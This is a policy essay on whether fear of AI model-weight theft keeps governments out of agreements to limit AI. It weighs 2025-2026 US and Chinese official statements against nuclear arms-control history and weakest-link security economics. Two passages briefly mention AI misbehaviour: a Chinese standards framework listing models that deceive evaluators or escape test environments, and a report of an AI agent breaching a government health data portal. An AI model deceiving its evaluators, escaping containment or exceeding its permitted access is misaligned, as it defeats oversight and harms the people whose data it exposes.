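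Most government statements on the subject from 2025 and 2026 express one of four fears: that a rival will not stop, that it copies models by distillation, that it steals model weights, or that a proposed limit is meant to hold their own country back. American officials mainly voice the first two, and Chinese officials the last. In the statements discussed below, as the press reported them, nobody gave weight theft as a reason for refusing limits.

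### What American officials fear

In May 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance whether the US government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance replied that he didn't know, because China might not pause, which could leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI. He would have had the same worry even if every American model were perfectly secure. His answer leaves open what he would want if China did pause, so it fits a stag hunt as well as a prisoner's dilemma.

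President Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown on Monday 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei published his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", according to The Insider, a Russian-language news site relaying a Washington Post report. He usually argues that regulation would inhibit American innovation and help China lead, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Trump and Amodei disagree about a slowdown, but a Bloomberg article carried by NDTV points out that both want to keep China from catching up.

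Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a slightly different reason in November. He said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This counts against an American pause more than against a joint one, since a joint pause would preserve the American lead, though only if nobody stole the leading model. Bessent did not discuss theft in his reported remarks.

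Officials have been much more specific about copying. In an April 2026 memo, the White House made its accusation of industrial-scale distillation and promised to work with American companies against the practice, Semafor reported. The companies had already begun to share information about such attempts. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint statement naming six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It set out which American systems each had distilled and why, according to The Business Times' *China ‘willing’ to hold AI talks with US despite row over models* (2026).

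In press accounts of the memo and the joint statement, the agencies and the White House use distillation to justify defences and possible penalties, and don't mention limits on their own companies. These complaints could easily be used to argue against a limit agreement, since a country that copies whatever others release can also copy from members that have stopped.

Washington's actions are also evidence of its priorities. By mid-September, according to the Bloomberg article, the administration had held off on sanctioning companies it accused of distilling and on taking harsher measures against chip smuggling in Southeast Asia. It was also open to selling China Nvidia's H200, an advanced chip though not the best. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution attributed the caution to China's control of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for precision weapons and other products. The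 willingness to sell the H200 is mild evidence that weight theft was not the administration's main concern, because a thief needs chips to run a stolen model. That evidence weakened when the Commerce Department tightened its rules on 16 November and Trump said four days later that he wanted China to get only older chips.

### How Chinese officials answer

China's commerce ministry replied to the three agencies within a day. A spokesperson called their accusation groundless, but also described distillation as a "common practice" by which developers everywhere learn from one another. The spokesperson also suggested that American companies might be distilling Chinese models. The ministry promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies in the name of fighting distillation. In the same statement, it offered talks on AI.

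The two governments disagree about whether distillation is wrong at least as much as about whether it happened. They could hardly have the same dispute about stolen weights, because a government can defend learning from a competitor's public product but would have to deny breaking into the competitor's data centre.

A few days later the ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan (2026) observes in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the ministry treated a chief executive's personal post as White House policy. Trump's rejection of a slowdown shows that it was not. Still, the suspicion has some basis in the essay. Amodei eventually wants cooperation with China, but he also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator quoted by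 the state-run Global Times, objected to this combination.

China's foreign ministry was vaguer. When Reuters asked it on 14 September about the calls to slow down, a spokesman said that spreading threat narratives and engaging in confrontation would only disrupt the global governance of AI. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express, reads this as a response to Amodei's framing rather than a position on any way of pacing development. That seems right, so the answer shouldn't count as a Chinese refusal.

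China's minister of state security argued in a magazine published under the country's internet regulator that some countries use their advantages in AI to restrict others' access to advanced technology, and call it protecting national security. The passage quoted by The Insider is about export controls, and the article came out the same weekend as Amodei's essay, so he may well have written it beforehand, although The Insider presents it as a reply to the proposed slowdown. The minister runs China's main civilian intelligence agency, so he is the official most likely to worry in public about foreign spies taking Chinese models, but in the quoted passage he complains that China can't get what others have.

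That is less surprising in a country whose leading companies publish most of their best models. A foreign spy does not need to steal the weights of Kimi K3 if Moonshot lets everyone download them. Chinese regulators do worry about information leaving the country in other ways. One example in the Bloomberg article is resellers on Chinese shopping sites who sell access to Claude and pass customers' questions to servers abroad.

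A non-binding framework from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, suggests that at least part of the Chinese state does take loss of control of AI seriously. The risks it lists include models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. On 28 September a foreign ministry spokesman said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and that China was willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026).

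China has refused to sign a non-binding blueprint for responsible military use of AI. McBride and Thierer (2025) mention the refusal in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* but give no official reason for it.

### The autumn talks

The two governments were already holding talks on AI while their officials traded these accusations. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts the talks with Trump's public rejection of guardrails. Bessent and China's Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired the first round in September, as part of wider trade negotiations. Tying AI to trade makes sense for Beijing, which wants relief from export controls more than it wants rules for AI.

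The second round was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan. Neither government appears to have published an outcome by early December, and it is unclear whether the meeting went ahead as planned.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump told reporters that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" because AI might be "too super". He didn't explain what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. According to China's official news agency, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

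It would be unwise to rely only on Trump's account of the September summit. He announced afterwards that Xi had seemed to like the name "super intelligence", but the Chinese foreign ministry would say only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Even the understanding about human control of military decisions remains vague. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it.

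If Trump was serious about guardrails, he changed his position in about two months without citing any improvement in how American companies protect their model weights. Espionage was in the news at the time, but Bessent said that the spying allegations surrounding the former head of Nvidia had not come up at the meeting. This is some evidence against premise 4, at least for modest forms of cooperation. A cap on the best models would be a much bigger step, and a government that accepted guardrails might still refuse a cap because it feared theft.

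### Governments with less to lose

In February 2025, Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which did not cap AI development. A British government spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not do enough on the harder questions of national security, but did not mention the theft of models.

The European Union and France want to depend less on American companies. McBride and Thierer describe the EU's interest in "digital sovereignty" and President Macron's calls for more AI development in Europe. A cap at today's frontier might be bad for them because it would take effect before European companies had caught up. If they refused a cap for that reason, their motive would be close to China's.

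Australia's experience could push a government toward an agreement. Australia announced that an OpenAI agent, a model acting on its own, had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A country with no frontier developer can be harmed by other people's models even if it has no weights worth stealing. Fear of losing a lead to theft can directly affect only the few states that have one, so premise 4 is a claim about the United States and perhaps two or three others. The premise still matters, because a cap without the United States would achieve little.

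### Eleven statements and what their silence means

The table collects the official positions described above, leaving out those given only in support of talks.

| Who | When | Reason or complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Vice President Vance | May 2025 | China might not pause |
| White House memo | April 2026 | Chinese companies distil American models |
| NSA, FBI and CISA | September 2026 | Six named companies distil American models |
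| President Trump | September 2026 | Holding back would help China lead |
| Treasury Secretary Bessent | November 2026 | America needs its lead to defend itself |
| Chinese commerce ministry, on distillation | September 2026 | The charge is a pretext for containing China |
| Chinese commerce ministry, on Amodei's essay | September 2026 | America seeks technological hegemony |
| Chinese foreign ministry | September 2026 | Threat narratives disrupt governance |
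| Chinese state security minister | September 2026 | Some countries deny others technology in the name of security |
| Britain | February 2025 | The Paris declaration was unclear and weak on security |
| The EU and France | By January 2025 | Europe depends too much on American companies |

As reported, none of the eleven statements gives the theft of model weights as a reason for refusing limits. Trump's rejection of a slowdown and Britain's refusal to sign the Paris declaration are the only clear refusals among them. The White House memo and the agencies' joint statement may mention stolen weights, but press coverage of both is about distillation, and the reported complaint about distillation does not concern limits on AI.

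How much should this silence count against premise 4? It depends on how likely a frightened government would be to speak up. Suppose someone begins by thinking it a toss-up whether fear of theft influences Washington. Suppose also that a government with this fear would keep it out of its public statements 60 percent of the time, and that a government without it would say nothing about it 95 percent of the time. After the silence, the probability that the fear matters is

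0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.39.

For illustration, if a government that feared theft would keep quiet about it 90 percent of the time, its silence would lower the probability that it has this fear only slightly, from 50 to about 49 percent. Each further statement that omits theft would lower the probability by less, because officials of one government coordinate what they say.

A government worried about model theft would probably often keep quiet about it. An official who says that American models are easy to steal embarrasses American companies and encourages thieves. To accuse China of a particular theft, he might have to reveal how American intelligence learned of it. Distillation is easier to talk about because the evidence is in the victim's own customer records. Anthropic, for example, could count nearly 300,000 requests that it says Moonshot routed through Claude and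 passed off as its own work. Officials also haven't had to list every objection to a cap, because nobody has formally proposed one.

In September, Trump could have replied to Amodei that China would steal American models and overtake the United States if it paused. That would have been an effective reply and a more serious charge than distillation. American officials were already accusing Chinese companies by name, so politeness can't explain why they didn't make the argument. Their silence is weak evidence that fear of theft isn't a leading reason the United States refuses limits. It doesn't show that the fear is absent, but these statements don't support the claim that it keeps states out of agreements.

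### How large a lead is enough

Company leaders do talk about weight theft. Zhao notes that Amodei's essay lists preventing it, blocking chip sales and restricting distillation among the ways to preserve the American lead. Amodei thinks the size of that lead limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves, and he argues that if they slow down more than that, Chinese projects that haven't slowed "will pull ahead".

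Amodei's rule limits how long American companies can slow down to the length of their lead over Chinese ones. If that lead is about seven to nine months, the six-week delay that Anthropic announced in November uses up between 15 and 20 percent of it, assuming that other American companies do the same and Chinese ones carry on as before. The theft of the best model would eliminate most of the remaining lead. This is essentially the argument that the risk of theft discourages restraint, though it comes from a company and concerns a slowdown that China doesn't share. Amodei doesn't treat theft as a reason to refuse restraint. He wants companies to guard their weights so that they can slow down and still keep their lead, and he also wants Washington to seek an agreement with Beijing.

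Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI policy organisation GovAI, doubts that any lead will seem large enough. On a visit to Washington, Qian heard from several people that tighter export controls and better defences against distillation would put America further ahead and so make it more comfortable with pacing. When Qian asked how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer. Amodei's essay doesn't give a number either, since he wants the lead to be "as large as possible". A government with this aim can always put off slowing down until the lead is larger.

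Qian thinks the trouble is partly psychological. American policymakers see that Chinese models are behind, but worry about China's other strengths, such as its engineers, its power stations, its data and the popularity of its free models. Qian argues that these strengths matter little to who leads at the frontier during a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but industry uses nearly two-thirds of it, and extra power can't make up for a shortage of chips. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Only about 1.1 percent of the text on the web is in Chinese, so Chinese and American companies train largely on the same material.

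Some people have said how large a lead they want. Aschenbrenner wanted one to two years, and Anthropic's better scenario for 2028 has a lead of about the same length. But neither speaks for a government, and Qian asked when policymakers would be satisfied. Anthropic's own delay is a better counterexample, because the company slowed down with a lead well short of the one it hoped for. A six-week delay is a small sacrifice, though, and doesn't show whether a government would accept a large one.

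Governments also have a less psychological reason to distrust the measured lead. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model and kept it secret, comparisons of public models wouldn't include it. A government that thinks this possible has grounds to believe that its real lead is smaller than benchmarks suggest. Fear of theft could therefore influence policy even if officials never mention it in public.

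But a bigger lead doesn't protect against theft, because a thief who copies the best model closes an 18-month gap as completely as an eight-month one. A bigger lead helps against a rival catching up through its own research, and distillation controls help against one that learns from public products. If the people Qian met had been worried mainly about weight theft, they would presumably have asked for better-guarded data centres before asking for a longer lead.

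### Other explanations for refusing

McBride and Thierer explain in detail the case against limits that American officials usually state in a sentence. They wrote in January 2025 as think-tank scholars, so their views don't show what any particular official believes, but they are a good example of that case. They give two reasons unrelated to stolen model weights.

Opponents of binding limits on the American AI industry regard technological dominance as a key part of American security and think it would be foolish for the United States to accept such limits. They also distrust other states. They argue that states cheat on their commitments when their security or prosperity is at stake, and that rivals would use an American limit to catch up or race ahead simply by continuing their own work.

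McBride and Thierer's worry about inspection is closer to a fear of theft. They think competitors are highly unlikely to allow the deep access to models, data and code that inspectors would probably need to check that a country was keeping to an agreement. A government might refuse that access because it feared losing its secrets to the inspectors, but it would then be afraid of the agreement's other members rather than of an outsider.

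Trump's public statements fit a wish to win better than distrust. If he were mainly worried that China would cheat, one might expect him to ask for ways to check on it, but he has mostly talked about staying ahead. His "joint guardrails" could mean that he would restrain American companies if China did the same, but they could also cover only accidents and military decisions, which would leave both countries free to race. Bessent described the military understanding in those terms when he said that competition for AI supremacy would not affect it.

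China has a different problem with limits, because it is behind. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual deal. Beijing's complaints about hegemony and restricted access fit this explanation well. So does the account of Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai, who told Bloomberg that China wants Washington to remove containment measures such as export controls in return for cooperation on AI. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up. That belief would give China little reason to sign a freeze now.

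America's condition for slowing down is hard to reconcile with China's condition for signing. Suppose a freeze would preserve whatever gap exists on the day of signing. If the United States would sign only with a lead of at least 12 months, and China only if it were no more than six months behind, no gap would satisfy both. Widening the American lead before negotiations may therefore make the United States more willing to sign and China less willing.

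Better security could change the size of the lead that each country would accept. A lead is worth more if nobody can steal the models behind it, so the United States might settle for eight months instead of 12. But the same security would close off one of China's ways of catching up, so China might accept a gap of only four months instead of six. To agree to rules that protected every member's weights, China would probably want something in return, such as easier access to chips.

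## Nuclear agreements made under fear of spies and outsiders

Many governments have had to decide whether to limit nuclear weapons, and left detailed records of their reasons. Some knew that spies had taken secrets, or that a dangerous country would stay outside the agreement. If such fears usually determine whether states join, the records should show it. This section covers four cases, which are too few to settle the matter and can't include agreements that nobody proposed because the fear was too strong.

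### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority to control atomic energy. Violators would face automatic punishment, according to Carnegie Endowment (2005), and the United States would eliminate its own bombs once the authority could ensure that no other state was able to build one. The commission approved the plan by ten votes to none on 31 December. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further.

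By then Soviet spies had taken about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, according to the forum essay *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. Two of the spies had separately handed over the design of the plutonium bomb. The US government did not yet know how much they had taken, and it identified Klaus Fuchs, one of the two most important spies, only in 1949. In February 1946 the public learned that Soviet spies had been at work in Canada and the United States.

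The news reduced American support for international control, according to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). Even some atomic scientists backed away, amid rumours that Congress would investigate their colleagues. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project and opposed giving up the bomb, may have given the story to the press, although the FBI is also suspected. The historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argue that the publicity made it "political suicide" for President Truman to give up the American monopoly under any scheme that relied on trusting Moscow, according to a 2009 Times Higher Education review of their book, *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*.

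However, the United States made its offer four months after the scandal. Baruch's terms favoured America, which would have kept its bombs until the last stage, but the scandal doesn't explain that. A plan by the government's science adviser Vannevar Bush in November 1945 had already left the transfer of nuclear material until last. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that American officials also had a military reason to keep the bomb, since they saw Soviet troops as a threat to eastern Europe while their own army was shrinking.

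The Soviet Union, which rejected the Baruch Plan, was the state doing the spying. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* summarises his cables from the autumn of 1946, in which he approved a Soviet call for permanent international inspection after the Americans complained that Soviet proposals lacked any. But he may have wanted only to look reasonable. Andrei Gromyko, who negotiated for the Soviets, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb.

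Moscow feared inspectors because they could locate Soviet laboratories and uranium, which would help the Americans plan an attack. Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States could have withdrawn once it had the results. Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, objected that the Soviet Union held only two cards, its uranium and the state of its research, and would have to reveal both under the plan before the United States decided whether to continue.

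Fear of spies therefore made an agreement harder to reach, but it probably wasn't decisive. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough to cause it, and note that historians disagree about how much the espionage affected American policy. The thief in this case was a prospective member of the agreement rather than an outsider.

In the American debate, the people who expected to lose the nuclear lead were more willing to accept limits. Groves expected the monopoly to last for many years and persuaded Truman that it would. Bush and his fellow science administrator James Conant thought the Soviet Union could build a bomb fairly soon, and they were among the first to propose international control. However, they expected to lose the lead to Soviet scientists more than to Soviet spies.

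### The test ban, 1963

The Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space. After years of discussion, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated the text within ten days, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. France, which had tested its first bomb in 1960, and China, which was developing its own, did not sign.

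The negotiators knew that France and China would be outsiders. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had wanted France among the original signatories. He dropped this demand when the American envoy, Averell Harriman, accepted that it was important for France to join later, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the talks. Washington tried to win over President de Gaulle with a letter that hinted at help with nuclear weapons. It also told Harriman to warn the Russians that if they complained publicly about France, the United States would have to say something similar about China.

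The clearest evidence is the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy*, the minutes of a White House meeting in late July. The United States would not withdraw from the treaty merely because China announced that it wouldn't sign, but it would reconsider if China appeared to be about to test a weapon. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record* shows that American officials had already discussed a withdrawal clause with 60 to 90 days' notice, and that John McCone, the head of the CIA, preferred a shorter period. The final treaty required three months' notice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had concerns about the treaty but supported ratification.

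The American government had put in writing which actions by a country outside the treaty would make it reconsider its own membership. China took such an action in October 1964, when it tested its first bomb, but the United States stayed in and the treaty survived. Of the four cases, this is the strongest evidence against premise 4.

But members gave up little by staying in the treaty. They could still test underground, and routinely did, while France and China went on testing in the atmosphere for years, as National Security Archive (2003) recounts. Members could therefore keep improving their weapons, and their arsenals were far larger than China's. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be a rule against one dangerous way of training models, which would let companies continue by safer methods. Members would find it harder to tolerate outsiders under a cap that stopped them from training models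 altogether.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and A. Q. Khan

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them for the time being, while every other member promised not to acquire any. India refused to join. One reason given in American documents, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), was that it had "China at her back". India also objected to dividing the world into nuclear and non-nuclear states. Pakistan stayed out too, saying it would not join unless India did.

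India refused a limit partly because it feared China, a rival the limit would not disarm. But China already had its own bomb and didn't need to steal anything from India. American officials worried that a member could legally come close to having a weapon, then withdraw and build one quickly. They called this "nuclear pregnancy", but went ahead with the treaty anyway.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole designs from Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriched uranium in centrifuges. He worked for a Urenco subcontractor in the Netherlands, and in 1974 he spent time at Urenco's plant in Almelo, where he had access to secret centrifuge designs. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with copies of designs and the names of companies that made the parts. The forum essay attributes his spying to nationalism. Pakistan used the designs to produce weapons-grade uranium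 in the 1980s and tested its bombs in May 1998. Khan's network also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, all of which were NPT members when they began dealing with him.

Stolen technology in an outsider's hands did not break up the NPT, which kept gaining members. France and China both joined in 1992, although the Wilson Center describes France's attitude in the 1960s as ambivalent but ultimately acquiescent. The members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995. Brazil, which had once called it an affront to its sovereignty, joined in September 1998, four months after Pakistan's tests. The NPT has 191 parties, according to the draft AI treaty that accompanies If Anyone Builds It. In the NPT's first fifty years, only North Korea announced that it was leaving, and it did so to build its own bomb, not because an outsider had one.

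This is good evidence that an agreement can survive a successful theft, but weaker evidence of how the victim would react. The Netherlands had no nuclear weapons and no quarrel with Pakistan, so it did not lose a military lead. India had the most to fear, but it had never joined the agreement. Many other members could rely on American or Soviet protection against a nuclear-armed outsider, whereas a country that had stopped its own AI development might have nobody to protect it.

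### What the suppliers did about leaks

The countries that sold nuclear technology responded to leaks by jointly tightening their export rules. They were reacting to India's nuclear test of May 1974, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In 1975 Canada, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany and Japan began meeting in London, and they later became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. France took part although it was still outside the NPT, perhaps because export rules restrained its customers more than they restrained France.

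The group's guidelines, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published in 1978, listed the goods that a supplier should sell only if the buyer accepted IAEA inspections. Suppliers were also asked to be cautious about exporting technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, and to require buyers to guard what they bought. The IAEA had already issued recommendations on physically protecting nuclear material in 1975, and a 1980 convention made protection compulsory during international transport. Governments did not extend the compulsory rules to facilities at home until 2005, and the extension took effect in 2016.

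The guidelines did not stop Khan. He already had the designs, and Pakistan bought many of the parts from European companies, often choosing components that the control lists did not cover. The suppliers then lengthened the lists, and in 1992, after inspectors had uncovered a secret programme in Iraq, added goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses. Export controls can't recover a stolen design, but they can make using it slower and more expensive. None of the seven suppliers treated the leaks as a reason to give up on limits, even though most had strong commercial reasons to resist new ones.

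### The INF Treaty, 2019

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. China, which was never a party, had relatively few such missiles in 1987 but later built a great many. In 2017 the head of US forces in the Pacific told Congress that about 95 percent of China's missile force would violate the treaty if China were a member.

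President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the INF Treaty. He said it was unacceptable for America to keep to the agreement while Russia and China developed the missiles it banned. This is nearly the complaint in premise 3, that a member is worse off because an outsider can build what the member has given up. The formal American case, however, rested on a Russian missile, the 9M729, which Washington said broke the treaty. NATO's members supported the withdrawal on that ground.

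The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019 and tested a formerly banned type of missile 16 days later. In 2024 it sent a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines, which makes far more sense as a response to China than to Russia, so it is hard to believe that China was only an excuse for leaving. But the treaty had been in force for 31 years without China, and withdrawal would have been much harder to justify to allies if Russia had not violated it. Some officials probably would not have supported withdrawal if China had been bound by the treaty, but nobody can say whether China's absence would have been enough on its own.

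China could undermine the treaty without stolen missiles, and American fear of spies had once helped it build its own. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* recounts that the United States deported the aerospace engineer Qian Xuesen during the Cold War over unproven allegations of spying, and that he went on to build missile systems for China.

The INF case comes closest to what a government might fear from an AI cap. Fear of an outsider didn't stop the United States from joining, but it helped to end the agreement three decades later, once the outsider had built a strong missile force. If theft gave an outsider a frontier model, the same pressure could arise within months.

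### What a stolen design lacked

The Soviet Union had the American plutonium bomb design in 1945 and tested a copy in August 1949. It spent the intervening four years building reactors, producing plutonium and checking what its spies had sent. The historian David Holloway, whom the forum essay quotes, thinks Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, which would mean the theft saved two or three years. The historian Michael Gordin doubts that it saved any time, because the checking was so laborious, but accepts that it greatly reduced uncertainty. The essay mostly agrees with Holloway, reasonably, because checking a design is easier than inventing one.

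The other obstacle was getting nuclear material. The Western allies had bought up most of the world's high-quality uranium ore. Alan Nunn May, a spy in Canada, passed on 162 micrograms of uranium-235, but the Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, roughly 400 million times as much. Pakistan, too, needed years to build thousands of centrifuges and make them work, even with Khan's designs.

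Stolen weights are more like a stolen bomb than a stolen design, because an outsider with enough chips can use them at once. They are also easier to steal than a bomb, since the owner still has the original and may not notice that it was copied. According to the essay, spying should matter less if progress in AI comes mainly from making models larger, since there would be few decisive ideas to steal. That may be right about ideas, but nearly the opposite is true of weights, because the more a model costs to train, the more a thief saves by copying it.

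Chips are the best counterpart to uranium. According to the essay, controls on information and on materials can reinforce each other. The Soviet Union had enough poor ore to make plutonium, and the stolen design showed it how to turn plutonium into a bomb, so the leak made the allies' control of uranium less effective. Similarly, an outsider with too few chips to train a model as good as the stolen one can still use them to run it. The allies tried to buy up the good ore before their rivals could use it, but companies around the world already own AI chips or can rent them.

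The delay in the nuclear cases gave other governments time to respond. Kennedy's officials could decide to wait until China seemed about to test, because preparing a test takes time and the explosion is hard to hide. The suppliers spent years negotiating their lists while Pakistan was still building. Members of an AI agreement might get no such warning, so the NPT's survival is less reassuring for them, and detecting a theft early is more valuable than it was in the nuclear cases.

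A small gain in speed or certainty can also matter politically. In 1948 Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South. By 1950 he was willing, partly because he believed that Soviet nuclear weapons would deter the Americans from intervening. If the essay is right that this change depended on espionage, the theft contributed to a war even though the Soviet Union still had far fewer bombs than the United States.

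Governments tolerated nuclear outsiders partly because existing arsenals still deterred attack, as America's did after China's first nuclear test. Zaidi and Dafoe note that further weapons add little once a state can reliably strike back after an attack, and they see no obvious point at which AI's strategic value would level off in the same way. An outsider whose AI kept improving might find ways around its rivals' defences. The draft treaty accompanying *If Anyone Builds It* treats a single superintelligence outside the agreement as comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange.

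How much the nuclear record should reassure a government therefore depends on what it expects from AI. If a stolen model would be one useful weapon among many, the NPT is a reassuring precedent, because its members have lived for decades with a few nuclear-armed states outside the treaty. If the first country to get far enough ahead could disarm the rest, the record offers less guidance, because states have never been tested under a nuclear agreement on whether they would keep to its limits while another country worked toward such a lead.

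## Shared security requirements for members

Nuclear suppliers responded to leaks by agreeing on common rules, including that they should require buyers to guard what they bought. Members of an agreement to limit AI could likewise promise each other to protect their models' weights. A member can't get the same protection by securing only its own weights, because an outsider needs just one copy of a frontier model and can take it from the member with the weakest security.

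### The lowest dike

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described this sort of problem in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). He imagined a round, low-lying island divided into wedges, where each owner builds a dike along their own piece of coast. In a storm, the sea comes in over the lowest dike and floods the whole island, so making any other dike higher doesn't help. Hirshleifer called this kind of protection a weakest-link good.

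Protection against weight theft is nearly a weakest-link good, though the better-guarded members still count for something. Suppose that member i has a chance rᵢ of losing its weights in a given year, that break-ins are independent, and that a thief would value every member's weights equally. The chance of at least one theft is then

1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − rₙ).

Nobody knows the real risks, so the ones in this table are invented.

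| Members' yearly risks | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| Ten at 5% | 40% |
| Ten at 1% | 10% |
| Nine at 1%, one at 30% | 36% |
| Nine at 0%, one at 30% | 30% |
| Nine at 1%, one at 5% | 13% |
| Three at 1% | 3% |

If one of ten members is careless, the other nine could perfect their own security and reduce the joint risk of theft only from 36 to 30 percent. Bringing the careless member up to the others' current standard would reduce it to 10 percent.

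While members are not advancing their AI, a single theft in any year is enough to do the damage, so yearly figures understate the risk. If each of ten members has a 1 percent chance of a theft each year, the chance of at least one theft over ten years is 63 percent. To keep that ten-year risk to 10 percent, each member would have to cut its yearly risk to about 0.1 percent.

Break-ins probably wouldn't be independent. If all members used the same flawed chip, thefts would tend to happen together, and the chance of at least one would be lower than the formula gives. But an intelligence service chooses its targets. After failing against nine members, it can put all its effort into the tenth, whose 30 percent chance of being broken into then rises. This targeting seems likely to matter more than shared flaws, and it brings the problem closer to Hirshleifer's island.

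The weights would also differ in value. A poorly secured model adds almost no danger if anyone can download one that is at least as good.

### Why members wait for each other

Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal worked out the incentives in *Interdependent Security* (2003), using airline baggage as one example. An airline can screen every bag its own passengers check in and still lose a plane to a bag transferred from another carrier. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 began its journey in Malta, in a suitcase on another airline. The more careless other airlines are, the less an airline gains from buying a scanner.

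The same reasoning applies to weights. Suppose that unprotected weights have a 30 percent chance of being stolen and protected ones have none. A theft does 100 units of damage to every member, whoever the victim is, and a second theft adds nothing. With two members, protecting your weights saves you 0.3 × 100 = 30 if your partner has protected its own, but only 0.3 × 0.7 × 100 = 21 if it hasn't, because 30 percent of the time the outsider gets the model from your partner anyway. If protection costs 25, each member will protect its weights if the other does, but neither will do so alone, so the assurance problem also arises inside the agreement.

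The problem is worse with ten members. If none of the other nine have protected their weights, protecting yours saves you about 1.2. If all nine have, it still saves you 30. If protection costs 10, you would pay for it as long as no more than three of the others remained unprotected. So once six members have protected their weights, the other four have reason to follow, which Kunreuther and Heal call tipping. An agreement could use this by letting each member promise to protect its weights on condition that five others promise the same.

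If protection costs 50 per member, no member will buy it out of self-interest, even when all the others have. Yet protecting all ten members would cost 500 and prevent expected losses of about 970. Conditional promises can't fix this, because each member would rather let the others pay. The members would need a binding rule or a subsidy.

Companies have a similar problem. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that private firms are likely to spend too little on security because some of the harm from a breach falls on competitors and national security. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), also cites competitive pressure, as Brundage did. A cap on training would ease that pressure, but firms would still not bear all the harm from a breach.

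### A floor, some help and fewer copies

A minimum standard follows almost directly from the numbers, because members would gain little from raising their average security and a lot from ruling out the 30 percent case. It makes sense to tie the standard to the model rather than the country, so that only holders of frontier models have to meet the top level.

AI developers are far from sharing a common security standard. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some have committed to protecting their model weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. Because an agreement binds states, each state would have to impose the security requirements on its own companies. RAND has drawn on other industries to outline four ways to do this: standards that the government enforces, government authorisation for developers that want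 to sell to federal agencies, certification by an industry consortium, and self-regulation with more government help. Only the first looks strong enough for an agreement, because a company could opt out of the second and third and still hold a frontier model.

Even the first requirement would take time in the United States, where a president could sign a security promise long before anybody had to keep it. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that laboratories and data centres there are private property, that Congress controls legislation and spending, and that courts rule on owners' claims.

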